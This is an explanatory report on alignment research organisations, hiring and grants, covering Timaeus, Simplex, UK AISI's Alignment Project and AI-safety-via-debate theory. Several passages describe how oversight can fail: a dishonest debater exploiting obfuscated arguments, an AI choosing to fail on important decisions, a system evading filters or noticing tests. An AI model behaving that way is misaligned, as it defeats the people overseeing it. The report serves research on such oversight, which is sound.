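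In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai, Riechers and colleagues tested whether a transformer learns this geometry. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol produced by processes whose hidden states they knew, including one much like the machine above, but gave them only the symbols. They then calculated the correct belief state after each sequence and used linear regression to look for a fixed rule that turned the network's internal activity into those probabilities. They found one, and plotting its output reproduced the fractal.

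For that process, the odds of the next letter determine the belief state, so the network might have been tracking only those odds. A test on a second process ruled this out. That process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. If the observer knows where each group of three starts, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. The transformer represented these belief states differently even when the odds of the next bit were the same, though the researchers had to combine several layers to see the full pattern. Simplex concludes that a model trained on next-token prediction learns the process of belief updating.

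In a funding request, Simplex proposed that the same mathematics could explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. On this account, the model gradually infers which of many possible sources produced the text. Riechers had already led theoretical work on that kind of process, so the agenda could start from his results.

Real text doesn't come with a list of hidden states, and the number of possible states would be enormous. Ten independent machines with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but a network that tracks each machine separately needs only 20 numbers, two for each. Simplex reports in its *Research Scientist* advertisement that transformers split their beliefs this way. If this also holds in large models, searching them for belief states becomes much more practical. In another version of the advertisement, Simplex still listed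 finding these geometries in real language models as a goal.

### Who joined, and what they left

Daniel Murfet worked on algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and mathematical physics at the University of Melbourne before turning to statistical learning theory, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. In early 2025 he left academia to direct research at Timaeus. According to Resolution, this meant giving up tenure. He had been working with alignment researchers for about two years by then. Gietelink Oldenziel published an interview with him in February 2023, and Timaeus launched that October.

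Murfet had been interested in the mathematics even earlier. In 2021, before either of them had a job in alignment, Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis under him on phase transitions in neural networks. Carroll later published an introduction to singular learning theory for alignment researchers and worked on a grant. Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll* now lists him as an AI safety researcher whose position is partly funded by Timaeus.

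Most of the academics around Timaeus kept their posts at first. The collaborators named in its launch announcement included a statistician at Melbourne, a mathematical physicist with posts in Madrid and Romania, and postdocs in Amsterdam and at Brown University. By contrast, its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, came from physics by way of a health-tech start-up and MATS. In 2026 Timaeus announced a fellows programme for tenured faculty and senior researchers who want to contribute without leaving their universities. Few professors are likely to leave as Murfet did, so the programme will probably reach more of them than another job opening would.

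Simplex's founders, Riechers and Shai, came from research posts. MATS reports that Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics from the University of California, Davis, and spent five years as a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He also has a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering. Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and, according to MATS, was most recently a neuroscience researcher at Stanford. The Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation, supports their work (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*).

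### Theorists, engineers and the vacancies

McAleese counted eight people at Timaeus in 2025. By April 2026 it had about 20. Its vacancies give an idea of whom it wanted:

| Date | Posts advertised | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Two research assistants | Six-month contracts |
| January 2025 | Research lead, research scientist, research engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year |
| August 2025 | One research engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year |
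| January 2026 | Research scientists and engineers | $50–100 an hour |
| April 2026 | Three research scientists, one engineer, possibly a research lead | $80,000–200,000 a year |

The research scientist job at Timaeus includes a good deal of experimental work. The first duty listed in its January 2026 advertisement is running experiments in PyTorch, on models ranging from hundreds of parameters to tens of billions. In April 2026, Timaeus said it wanted three kinds of scientist: an experimentalist; a theorist who could prove theorems, preferably with a doctorate in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science; and a statistician to improve the random sampling behind all its measurements. An engineer would build the software and help run experiments on models of up to about 100 billion parameters.

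These posts show that a theoretical agenda had more openings for people who run experiments than for people who only prove theorems. They don't show how the existing 20 staff divide, and Timaeus doesn't seem to have published a breakdown. Timaeus didn't ask for in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory in any of the posts. It was willing to teach the theory to someone with the right general training, so it could choose from far more candidates than the few people who already know Watanabe's work.

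Simplex instead looks for people who can do rigorous mathematics and also "get their hands dirty with real models and data". In its other advertisement, Simplex prefers candidates with a doctorate in physics, computer science, neuroscience or mathematics and extensive machine-learning experience. Its *Senior Research Scientist* would design both theory and experiments. Combining these skills in one person saves a small team from translating between two kinds of specialist, but it excludes many good theorists. Timaeus might take an algebraic geometer with little programming experience, who would have trouble at Simplex.

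### Did growth make them more empirical?

Timaeus's work was largely empirical from the beginning, rather than shifting from theory to experiment as the group grew. Lau and colleagues' first paper introduced a way to measure networks, and both papers listed for 2024 report experiments on transformers. Of the 12 listed for 2025, about nine mainly present experiments or measuring tools. One exception is *Programs as Singularities*, a mathematical paper by Murfet and Will Troiani, published after Murfet had left Melbourne. Growth brought more experiments on bigger models, which need engineers.

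Simplex also began with an experiment. Its plans have shifted from processes its founders designed towards real language models, but it still intends to extend the theory to more complex tasks.

The merger with Resolution further weakens the argument that growth drives out theory. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK's AI Security Institute had together founded the organisation, then called Sequent. It had nearly 30 staff in the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Besides the five agent-foundations researchers, it has begun to recruit philosophers to examine what concepts such as honesty and deference should mean for an AI system. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists the ability to run experiments only as a bonus. Even if Resolution grows to 60 people without hiring more agent-foundations researchers,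 those five will make up 8% of its staff, compared with about 1% of the field in McAleese's count.

Money made much of this possible. Timaeus's highest salary in April 2026 was $200,000, including a bonus for working near its offices. Resolution expects most capable philosophers to start at $236,000 or $346,000, and its theorists didn't have to become experimenters to get these salaries. The higher figure is close to the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment engineers.

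AI tools may also make theorists more useful. Timaeus reported in April 2026 that AI assistants already did calculations, ran experiments and wrote code there, and that checking and directing this work had become its main bottleneck. It therefore wanted people who had supervised graduate students, which experienced academics have often done for years and young engineers usually haven't. Resolution argues that theory also helps people decide which automated projects are worth pursuing, and suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, people who can do this will still be needed as software gets faster.

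### Iliad

Iliad organises conferences for people who do this sort of mathematics. The first, ILIAD, opened in Berkeley on 28 August 2024. Its organisers, who included Gietelink Oldenziel, planned for more than 100 people and combined scheduled talks with sessions proposed by participants. Subjects included singular learning theory, computational mechanics and agent foundations. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, later praised it as a rare place where research was going in the right direction. The second conference, ODYSSEY, ran in Berkeley from 25 to 29 August 2025, and Timaeus lists PIBBSS and Simplex as partners.

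At such a conference, a university mathematician can spend a week with people who can tell her whether her speciality is useful, without having to change jobs. Timaeus helped to offer a longer programme in Sydney, six weeks on the mathematics of AI safety in November and December 2025. Its organisers believed that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked "a clear entry point into the subject". If they were right, mathematicians were held back less by a lack of interest than by a lack of questions they could recognise as belonging to their own field.

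Iliad has since moved into training. After a pilot residency with PIBBSS, it opened applications for a taught course, the Iliad Intensive, and for a research fellowship. It doesn't seem to have published attendance figures, admission rates or later careers for any of its events or programmes, so its record can't yet be compared with that of ARENA or MATS. The conferences have clearly brought the theoretical agendas together, but it is unknown whether they have helped anyone new get a job.

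### Looking where the mathematics is

Murfet was supervising work on singular learning theory in 2021, and Riechers studied prediction for years before he co-founded Simplex. In both cases the tool came before the alignment agenda. One might therefore suspect that these groups study learning coefficients and belief states because they know how to, and that the central difficulty of alignment lies elsewhere.

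Some agent-foundations researchers compare studying neural networks through the shape of their loss functions to learning arithmetic by examining a calculator's transistors. The transistors determine every answer, but someone who wants to understand addition should study numbers. By the same reasoning, these researchers think that understanding what an AI system is trying to do requires a theory of goals, and they don't expect to get one from studying loss functions.

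Defenders of the mathematical approach answer with an analogy to genetics. Cataloguing the visible features that children share with their parents would never have explained inheritance, which required understanding genes and how they produce those features. The defenders also worry that an AI system that understood its own lower levels better than people do could exploit those levels unnoticed. The critics reply that no amount of low-level knowledge would stop such a system, so it is better to learn how to build one without harmful goals. The two sides disagree about whether goals can be understood without first understanding the networks that have them, and neither has shown that it is right.

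A more specific weakness of singular learning theory is that Watanabe's theorems describe an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings at once. Actual training adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce the loss, so the theorems needn't hold for it. Timaeus has responded by measuring the learning coefficient during ordinary training, and the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found suggest that it reflects real changes in the network. But they found those stages in small transformers, which are weak evidence about a superintelligent system.

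Timaeus's leaders accept part of the broader objection. In announcing Resolution, they and their co-founders wrote that singular learning theory might provide "the knobs" for influencing a model but "not the settings". Even if the theory identified when a model learns to deceive its supervisors and which training examples would prevent it, someone would still have to recognise deception in answers too difficult for people to check. Resolution hopes that research on scalable oversight will provide a way to do this, and it pursues several agendas together so that one can fill the gaps in another. If the agendas do fit together, the objection is weaker against Resolution than it was against Timaeus as a separate group.

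Shai says people who disagree with mainstream alignment research should prove their point by doing something better. He thinks experiments protect against beautiful ideas that lead nowhere. Simplex's belief-state experiment meets that standard as a test of the theory, because it might not have found the fractal. It did not test whether the theory helps to align a model, and nobody can run that test until Simplex has working tools for large language models.

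## British public grants for theorists who stay in universities

Daniel Murfet gave up tenure to work on alignment at Timaeus. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now pays academics to work on alignment without leaving their universities, through a fund called the Alignment Project. AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025).

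The £15 million, about $20 million at Transformer's exchange rate, was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

### Terms, applicants and awards

AISI's early partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later. By February 2026, total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

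UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* invites researchers "from computer sciences to cognitive science". The 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI also offers cloud computing and advice from its own alignment team. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes launch terms that include up to £5 million for computing.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from DSIT, the government department that AISI belongs to. The timetable in AISI's *How to apply* allowed only a week between the deadline and the first-stage results. If AISI kept to it, the shortlist is only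 a rough guide to how many good proposals there were.

If AISI spends the whole £27 million on the 60 projects, the average grant is £450,000. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, the money would employ 135 people for two years, though computing and other expenses will reduce that number. If a quarter of the money went to theorists, it would support about 34, nearly three times the 12 in McAleese's count.

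### How much of it is theory

AISI describes three of the funded projects, and the recipients' institutions describe another five. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers two, Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, covers two, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany covers one. These eight can be classified roughly as follows:

| Project | Kind of work |
|---|---|
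| LawZero: an AI system designed to judge sources and reason openly | Empirical |
| ELLIS Institute: whether models can tell when someone is testing them | Empirical |
| Linglong Kong, Amii: correcting bad behaviour by further training | Empirical |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford: a more predictable training method taken from physics | Both |
| Bei Jiang, Amii: statistics for very rare failures | Both |
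| Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT: economic theory of rules and incentives for AI | Theoretical |
| Ben Van Roy, Stanford: a mathematical model of how training produces misaligned systems | Theoretical |
| John Duchi and colleagues, Stanford: what data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Theoretical |

That makes three theoretical projects, three empirical and two that combine both, though Duchi's may include experiments. Eight projects are weak evidence about the other 52, especially as AISI picked its three to show the range of the portfolio. Even if the eight were a random sample, the theoretical share of all 60 could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to three-quarters. But a tenth would still be well above the 2% in McAleese's count.

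### Why AISI wants theorists

Irving (2025) writes in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that a core theme of AISI's fund is to increase the number of experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory who work on safety, including people new to the subject. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, was writing to users of Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and invited them to a conference in London that October. The institute says in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community "currently underrates".

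The main argument for theory is that tests may not be enough when an AI system is searching for ways around them. Andrea Lincoln, a theoretical computer scientist at Boston University who advises the fund, argues on UK AISI's website that provable guarantees suit cases where a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure". A filter that blocks 10,000 sample attacks might still fail against the next one if an AI system can try millions of variations and keep whichever works. A proof would cover all of those variations, if its assumptions hold.

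BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI also contributed because it wants to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop scaling. The company thinks outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

### Debate before a weaker judge

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists problems for complexity theorists. Many concern *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to train an AI system on questions too hard for people to answer. Two models argue in a zero-sum game, and a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, the models should learn to be honest.

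For example, a judge might want to know the total of 1,024 payments but have time to look up only one. One model, the claimant, gives a total of £500,000, and the other, the challenger, disputes it. The claimant splits the list in half and gives a total for each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to £500,000. The challenger picks the half it thinks is wrong, and the claimant splits that half the same way. After ten rounds one payment is left, and the judge looks it up.

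If the original total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, so a challenger that knows all the payments can follow the error down to a single payment and win. If the total is right, an honest claimant can always give correct figures, and the challenger has no error to find. The honest model therefore wins in both cases, and the judge does ten additions instead of 1,023. A list of a million payments would take 20 rounds.

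Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, shows how far this method extends. Suppose the judge can only do calculations whose number of steps grows as a polynomial in the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. With one adviser, she can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a large sudoku. Irving and colleagues proved that two perfect debaters would let her settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out which player can force a win in the game Hex, on a board of any size. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains much harder problems than those a single adviser could help her settle.

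The weak point is the assumption that the debaters are perfect. Suppose the claimant has inflated one payment, and the challenger knows the true total from a bank statement but has never seen the separate payments. The challenger knows the claimant is wrong but has to guess which half contains the error. Its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so the honest challenger nearly always loses. In a complicated argument, even the dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. The institute's research agenda, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, concludes that honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debates.

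### What the newer proof assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* (2025) to avoid this problem. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims. The estimator gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability it can show is wrong.

In the payments example, the estimator could give each payment a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being correct and still reject the total, since one false payment makes the total wrong. The prover could show that a genuine payment deserved 100%, but this would barely strengthen its case for the total.

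Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, when neither model can do better by changing its strategy, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. One condition is that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument made of 100 independent steps, all of them necessary, isn't stable. An argument decided by a majority of five independent tests is:

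| Argument | Chance that each part is right | Chance that the conclusion is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 necessary steps | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 necessary steps | 98.9% | 33% |
| Majority of five tests | 90% | 99.1% |
| Majority of five tests | 89% | 98.9% |

In the second row, each estimate in both arguments is one percentage point lower, which makes the long chain unreliable but hardly affects the tests. But the tests help only if they are independent. AISI points out that human judges' biases are highly correlated, so five judges who share a bias may be little better than one.

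The theorem also requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover, by a factor that depends on the argument. The prover must judge probabilities accurately enough to know which claim to pursue. Where part of an argument is unstable, the proof assumes that everyone knows the right answer to that part, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

It is also unclear whether training could ever produce the estimator, because the proof that a good estimator exists uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. For a problem of size 60, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs 216,000 of them, and a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes almost at once. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 37 years.

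AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable in general and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time algorithm would work. This needs a mathematician, because an engineer can't rule out a fast algorithm by testing many slow ones. A complexity theorist could start on the question without learning PyTorch or building a language model.

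Even a complete proof would not rule out every failure, because the guarantees AISI expects from learning theory allow a small share of failures, ε. If ε is 0.1%, a million decisions will include about 1,000 failures. Random failures might do little harm, but an AI system that could choose when to fail might do so on the decisions that matter most.

Simon Marshall is an example of the sort of person who can do this research. His doctorate at Leiden was in quantum computing, partly on quantum complexity theory, and he did a few AI safety projects during it. He now works at AISI, mainly on debate and complexity theory.

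AISI's list also includes questions from other agendas. AISI asks for a proof of a conjecture from ARC's work on heuristic arguments, and suggests using singular learning theory to predict which changes in training data would alter a model's behaviour. A professor with a grant can therefore work on ARC's problems even if ARC has no vacancy.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is older than the Alignment Project and has more than twice its budget. Transformer puts the budget at £59 million and dates the programme's announcement to 2024. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory, formal verification and "sociotechnical integration", which concerns how the technology would fit into society.

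Formal verification means proving that a system meets an exact specification. To prove that an AI controller will never overload a power grid, for example, engineers need a mathematical model of the grid. They might assemble it from separate models of generators, cables and batteries, but they would need to know that what they had proved about each part still held for the whole. Category theory, a branch of mathematics that deals partly with how structures combine, can supply rules for joining the models. As with Martinez Suñé's planning software, the guarantee would still depend on how accurate the description was.

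ARIA recruits for particular kinds of mathematics, while AISI published questions for many disciplines and let academics propose projects. ARIA's approach suits a category theorist who wants to keep using her methods, but it is less useful to an economist or a complexity theorist. ARIA's budget doesn't show how many of the mathematicians it recruited were new to AI safety.

In September 2026, ARIA still listed Safeguarded AI as open for funding, alongside a programme called Scaling Trust. DSIT had announced in February a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer, but AISI's plans then changed. By August, applications were closed, and UK AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

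### New research or old research with a new name

A grant can relieve a shortage of posts by paying for postdocs and students. It can also bring in more candidates, because a professor who tries alignment for two years and decides it doesn't suit her still has her job. If supervisors are scarce, she can supervise newcomers herself. But she may not know which problems matter, so AISI offers grant holders the chance to discuss ideas with its own researchers. Spending an hour a week on each of 60 projects would take those researchers the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs.

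The first round suggests that a lack of money was limiting this kind of research. The fund grew from about £15 million to £27 million between launch and the awards, and OpenAI said that its share would only increase the number of vetted projects AISI could support. OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 grants of average size. Unless AISI lowered its standard to spend the extra money, it had more good proposals than it could originally afford. But academics who want a grant may not be willing to leave their universities, so ARC or Resolution couldn't necessarily have hired them.

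It is harder to tell how much of the research depends on the grants. Silverstein had already helped to develop the training method that her project will test, and Bergemann and Morris are applying the kind of economics they already do. AISI may want this, since expertise is the reason to fund an outsider. But an academic could also add a paragraph about alignment to a proposal for work she was going to do anyway. In *Grants*, UK AISI asks applicants to a separate scheme, the Challenge Fund, for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". For its first sift of Alignment Project proposals, AISI named relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability as criteria, none of which directly covers whether the research would happen without the grant.

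The 41 shortlisted projects that AISI turned down could help show how much difference the grants made. If 30 of those teams do the research anyway by 2028, most of the grants probably paid for work that would have happened without them. If only five do, the fund probably made a large difference. The comparison is imperfect because AISI presumably chose the stronger proposals, and some rejected teams will have found money elsewhere.

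By October 2026 the grants were about eight months old. The number of awards is known, as are some of the posts they pay for, including five full-time researchers for two years at the ELLIS Institute. It is too early to expect a theorem that repairs debate, or to know how many recipients will continue in alignment when the money ends. The recipients' junior staff take more of a risk than the recipients do, because a postdoc who starts on a two-year grant in 2026 will need another job in 2028 and may have to find it in another subject if no later round replaces the cancelled one.

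## What employers say they need

MATS has run two rounds of interviews to find out which kinds of researcher alignment employers hire. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports on 31 interviews that yams (a username), Carson Jones and colleagues held in the winter and spring of 2024. They spoke for between 30 minutes and two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They promised everyone anonymity and published the consensus in their own words, so readers can't tell how many of the 31 held a given view. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted another 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders.

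### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In 2024 the MATS team sorted researchers by their strengths instead of their job titles. An *Iterator* is a strong experimenter who gets results quickly and uses each one to choose the next experiment. The team named Ethan Perez as its main example, along with Neel Nanda. A *Connector* is a strong conceptual thinker who links theory to experiment and may start a new agenda. Examples are Paul Christiano of ARC and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood. An *Amplifier* knows enough to be useful as a researcher but is best at managing people and projects.

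Suppose a group wants to know why a language model answers more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test. An Iterator might try thirty versions of the prompt in two days, notice that the caution disappears when the prompt contains a spelling mistake, and investigate why. A Connector might think of two reasons why training would produce the behaviour, then design an experiment to distinguish between them. An Amplifier might discover that two colleagues are writing the same set of test questions, get them to share the work, and make sure the paper gets published.

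Most Connectors can run experiments themselves, and they use theory largely to decide which experiments matter. Shlegeris, for instance, designed Redwood's programming bootcamp. Someone who proves theorems about ideal agents and never works with a model doesn't clearly fit any of the three types. The MATS team wrote in a footnote that such people had few opportunities because most jobs and grants were for research on current kinds of AI system. Low demand for Connectors is therefore only indirect evidence about demand for pure theorists, which was probably even lower.

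### Who wanted whom in 2024

The team summarised what it heard as a ranking:

| Employer or field | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 FTE | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 FTE | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

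The large companies had a long backlog of experiments to run and questions to turn into experiments, so they wanted experienced Iterators who could do both. Almost every job also required excellent programming, because weaker developers get lost in such large codebases. University researchers, whom the ranking leaves out, also wanted Iterators most. But they valued Connectors more than the companies or small groups did, because academics like research that connects today's models to older ideas about artificial intelligence.

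Small groups had little use for Connectors because, according to yams and colleagues, most such groups form around one Connector, who has an idea and starts an organisation to pursue it. The founder then needs people to run the experiments. A second person with a different big idea would compete for the same few staff and money. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" researcher would help, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many people with ideas didn't have good ones.

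As a group approaches about 20 people, its founder can no longer manage everyone, and Amplifiers become the priority. Some growing groups would also have liked a manager with a strong research vision, but found that such people were often less willing to compromise. They looked for people skills first and left the vision to the existing leaders. A later review from spring 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, still lists research managers among the hardest people to find, though it draws partly on MATS's own interviews.

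A Connector whom no group wants could try to work independently, but funders told the MATS team that they had plenty of talented applicants and would prefer more proposals within a few established directions to many speculative new ones. The team inferred its ranking for independent research from that preference.

MATS and similar programmes were receiving many applications from aspiring Connectors. The team concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones, who weren't ready to refine their ideas or lead a group. Posts for these beginners were scarce, but the few experienced Connectors with a record of influential ideas could probably have found one, since most organisations would have made an exception for them. MATS responded by favouring Iterators in its intake, since they were easier to identify, train and place.

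### What a list of vacancies leaves out

One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Suppose ten groups each have a Connector as founder, seven other staff and two vacancies for Iterators. An interviewer who asked about hiring would find twenty openings for Iterators and none for Connectors, even though Connectors founded the groups that provide all 80 existing jobs.

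The authors agreed that they had deliberately said little about the need for people to found new organisations, a need they thought depended on wider questions of strategy. In another reply, one of them wrote that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. That would make Connectors about 2 or 3% of new hires. But if each Connector founded a group, their influence on which research gets done would be far larger than their share of hires.

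On LessWrong, where the same report appeared as *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a reader called Tsvi objected more broadly that it confused what employers and funders would pay for with what the alignment problem requires. If the people already in the field don't know how to solve the problem, their vacancies are a poor guide to what newcomers should do. Tsvi also described how the shortage could sustain itself. Funders see no promising young researchers who want to spend three years on the hardest questions, so they offer no money for it, and young researchers don't try because they see no funding.

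Ryan Kidd replied for MATS that the report described the jobs and grants that existed, without claiming which ones should exist. After further complaints, MATS changed the post's title. Kidd accepted part of the underlying concern, writing that capable newcomers had few mentors, jobs or grants that would let them mature as theorists, and that agent foundations seemed particularly short of good mentors. He wrote that anyone who disliked this should found organisations or petition funders, and he offered to consider paying for a successor to Refine.

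Given Tsvi's objection, the interviews are reasonable evidence about who could get hired in 2024 but weak evidence about whether the field would benefit from more theorists. An employer that expects nothing from agent foundations won't advertise jobs in it. MIRI, for instance, closed its agent foundations team even though it could afford to keep it.

A researcher from Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking. The team considered managers its most important hire and thought a lack of them would probably limit its growth. The researcher also thought the report had underrated research engineers, and said one of the team's best-known papers would have been "100% impossible" without them.

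A MATS author answered that the two accounts were compatible, because one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. A company building several safety teams from scratch would need one or two Amplifiers and five to ten Iterators for each team, and might promote some existing staff to manage them. An Amplifier can therefore be the most valuable next hire even where most vacancies are for Iterators, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between these two senses of "wanted most". The author also considered research engineers much like Iterators. But the ranking for small groups lists machine-learning engineers separately, so it is unclear how much of the demand for Iterators was demand for engineers.

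Job advertisements offer a partial check on the interviews. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers postings from March 2023 to March 2026 on a board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The board tags each posting with the main skills it requires. The tags show how often employers wanted software engineering from the people they hired to do research:

| Employer | Postings tagged "research" | Also tagged "software engineering" |
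|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 239 | 111 (46%) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 117 | 45 (38%) |
| Non-governmental organisations | 205 | 43 (21%) |
| Universities | 196 | 23 (12%) |

The high figure for AI companies fits what their staff told MATS and what the Anthropic researcher said about engineers. The figure for non-governmental organisations is low partly because the "research" tag includes policy research. The data has no tag for theory, so it can't show how many of these posts would have suited a mathematician.

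### What employers expected by late 2025

In interviews in late 2025, technical employers still preferred Iterators. But most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily running of experiments. Interviewees' predictions about future needs had differed in 2024, so some agreement seems to have formed since then.

The two studies are too different to measure that change. A different person conducted the second set of interviews, which also covered governance, and MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. The report doesn't say how many technical organisations MATS interviewed, so a majority could be a small number, such as eight out of 15. MATS also changed its definition of Connectors to people who create entirely new research paradigms. Far fewer people can do that than can link theory to experiment,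 so employers may have been predicting demand for a rarer kind of person than the 2024 study described.

Teichman added in a comment that the large AI companies still wanted Iterators, but admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. The companies had begun to look for people who were part Iterator and part Connector, or at least for Iterators with outstanding "research taste". This is the ability to recognise a promising question, judge how large a project it needs, and set priorities without constant guidance.

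In a smaller set of interviews for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the training organisation BlueDot similarly found that hiring managers at more than ten groups mainly wanted people who could lead work independently. MATS attributed much of employers' selectiveness to a lack of senior staff to supervise beginners. The preference for independent people could therefore come from the shortage of supervisors as much as from AI.

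Teichman's interviewees expected AI to widen the gap between experienced engineers and beginners as well. Experienced engineers got far more out of coding tools because they could spot bad design in a program that worked. For example, an AI tool might fix a slow database query by keeping a second copy of the data. A beginner might accept the change because the page now loads quickly, while a senior engineer would ask what happens when somebody updates only one copy. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical work over the next two to five years.

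The reasoning behind the forecast about Connectors can be made more exact. Suppose a project takes a Connector one week to choose and design, and an Iterator five weeks to carry out. One Connector then keeps five Iterators busy. If AI makes the experiments five times faster and leaves the choosing as slow as before, each Connector can keep only one Iterator busy:

| | Connectors | Iterators | Projects a week |
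|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| With AI, same output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With AI, same number of staff | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both cases with AI, Connectors make up half the staff instead of a sixth. But an employer hires more of them only if it wants more projects and can pay for the computing. If it wants only one project a week, it dismisses four Iterators and hires nobody. If AI also makes choosing experiments five times faster, Connectors are again a sixth of the staff. The forecast therefore depends on how much faster AI makes experiments, how much it helps with choosing them, and how employers use the time they save.

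### Code and experiments in 2026

The first part of the forecast has held up well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that the newest model made them about four times as productive. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

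Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in these claims. Other companies may use AI less. The 80% figure measures only who wrote the code, while engineers also decide what to build and find out why it failed. Anthropic's advertised pay for alignment engineers has not fallen. So far, the figures are better evidence that the job has changed than that the company needs fewer engineers.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 comes closer to alignment research itself. Its agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. Researchers first measure how well the weak supervisor does alone (the floor) and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers (the ceiling). They then train the strong model with only the weak model's guidance and calculate

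share of gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a score of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap, equivalent to a score of 64.6% in this example. The agents recovered 97%, equivalent to 79.4%.

The agents proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. They worked 800 hours in total, while the two people worked perhaps 80 if they kept ordinary weeks, so the comparison isn't hour for hour. But cost matters more than hours to an employer choosing between more agents and another junior Iterator, and computing for the agents cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

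The people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A researcher might have asked in advance whether a high score on the test would mean anything for larger models, and perhaps chosen a different test. Employers hoped Connectors would provide that sort of judgement, so the experiment fits their forecast. However, the 2024 study also expected Connectors to design experiments, and here the agents did all of the design.

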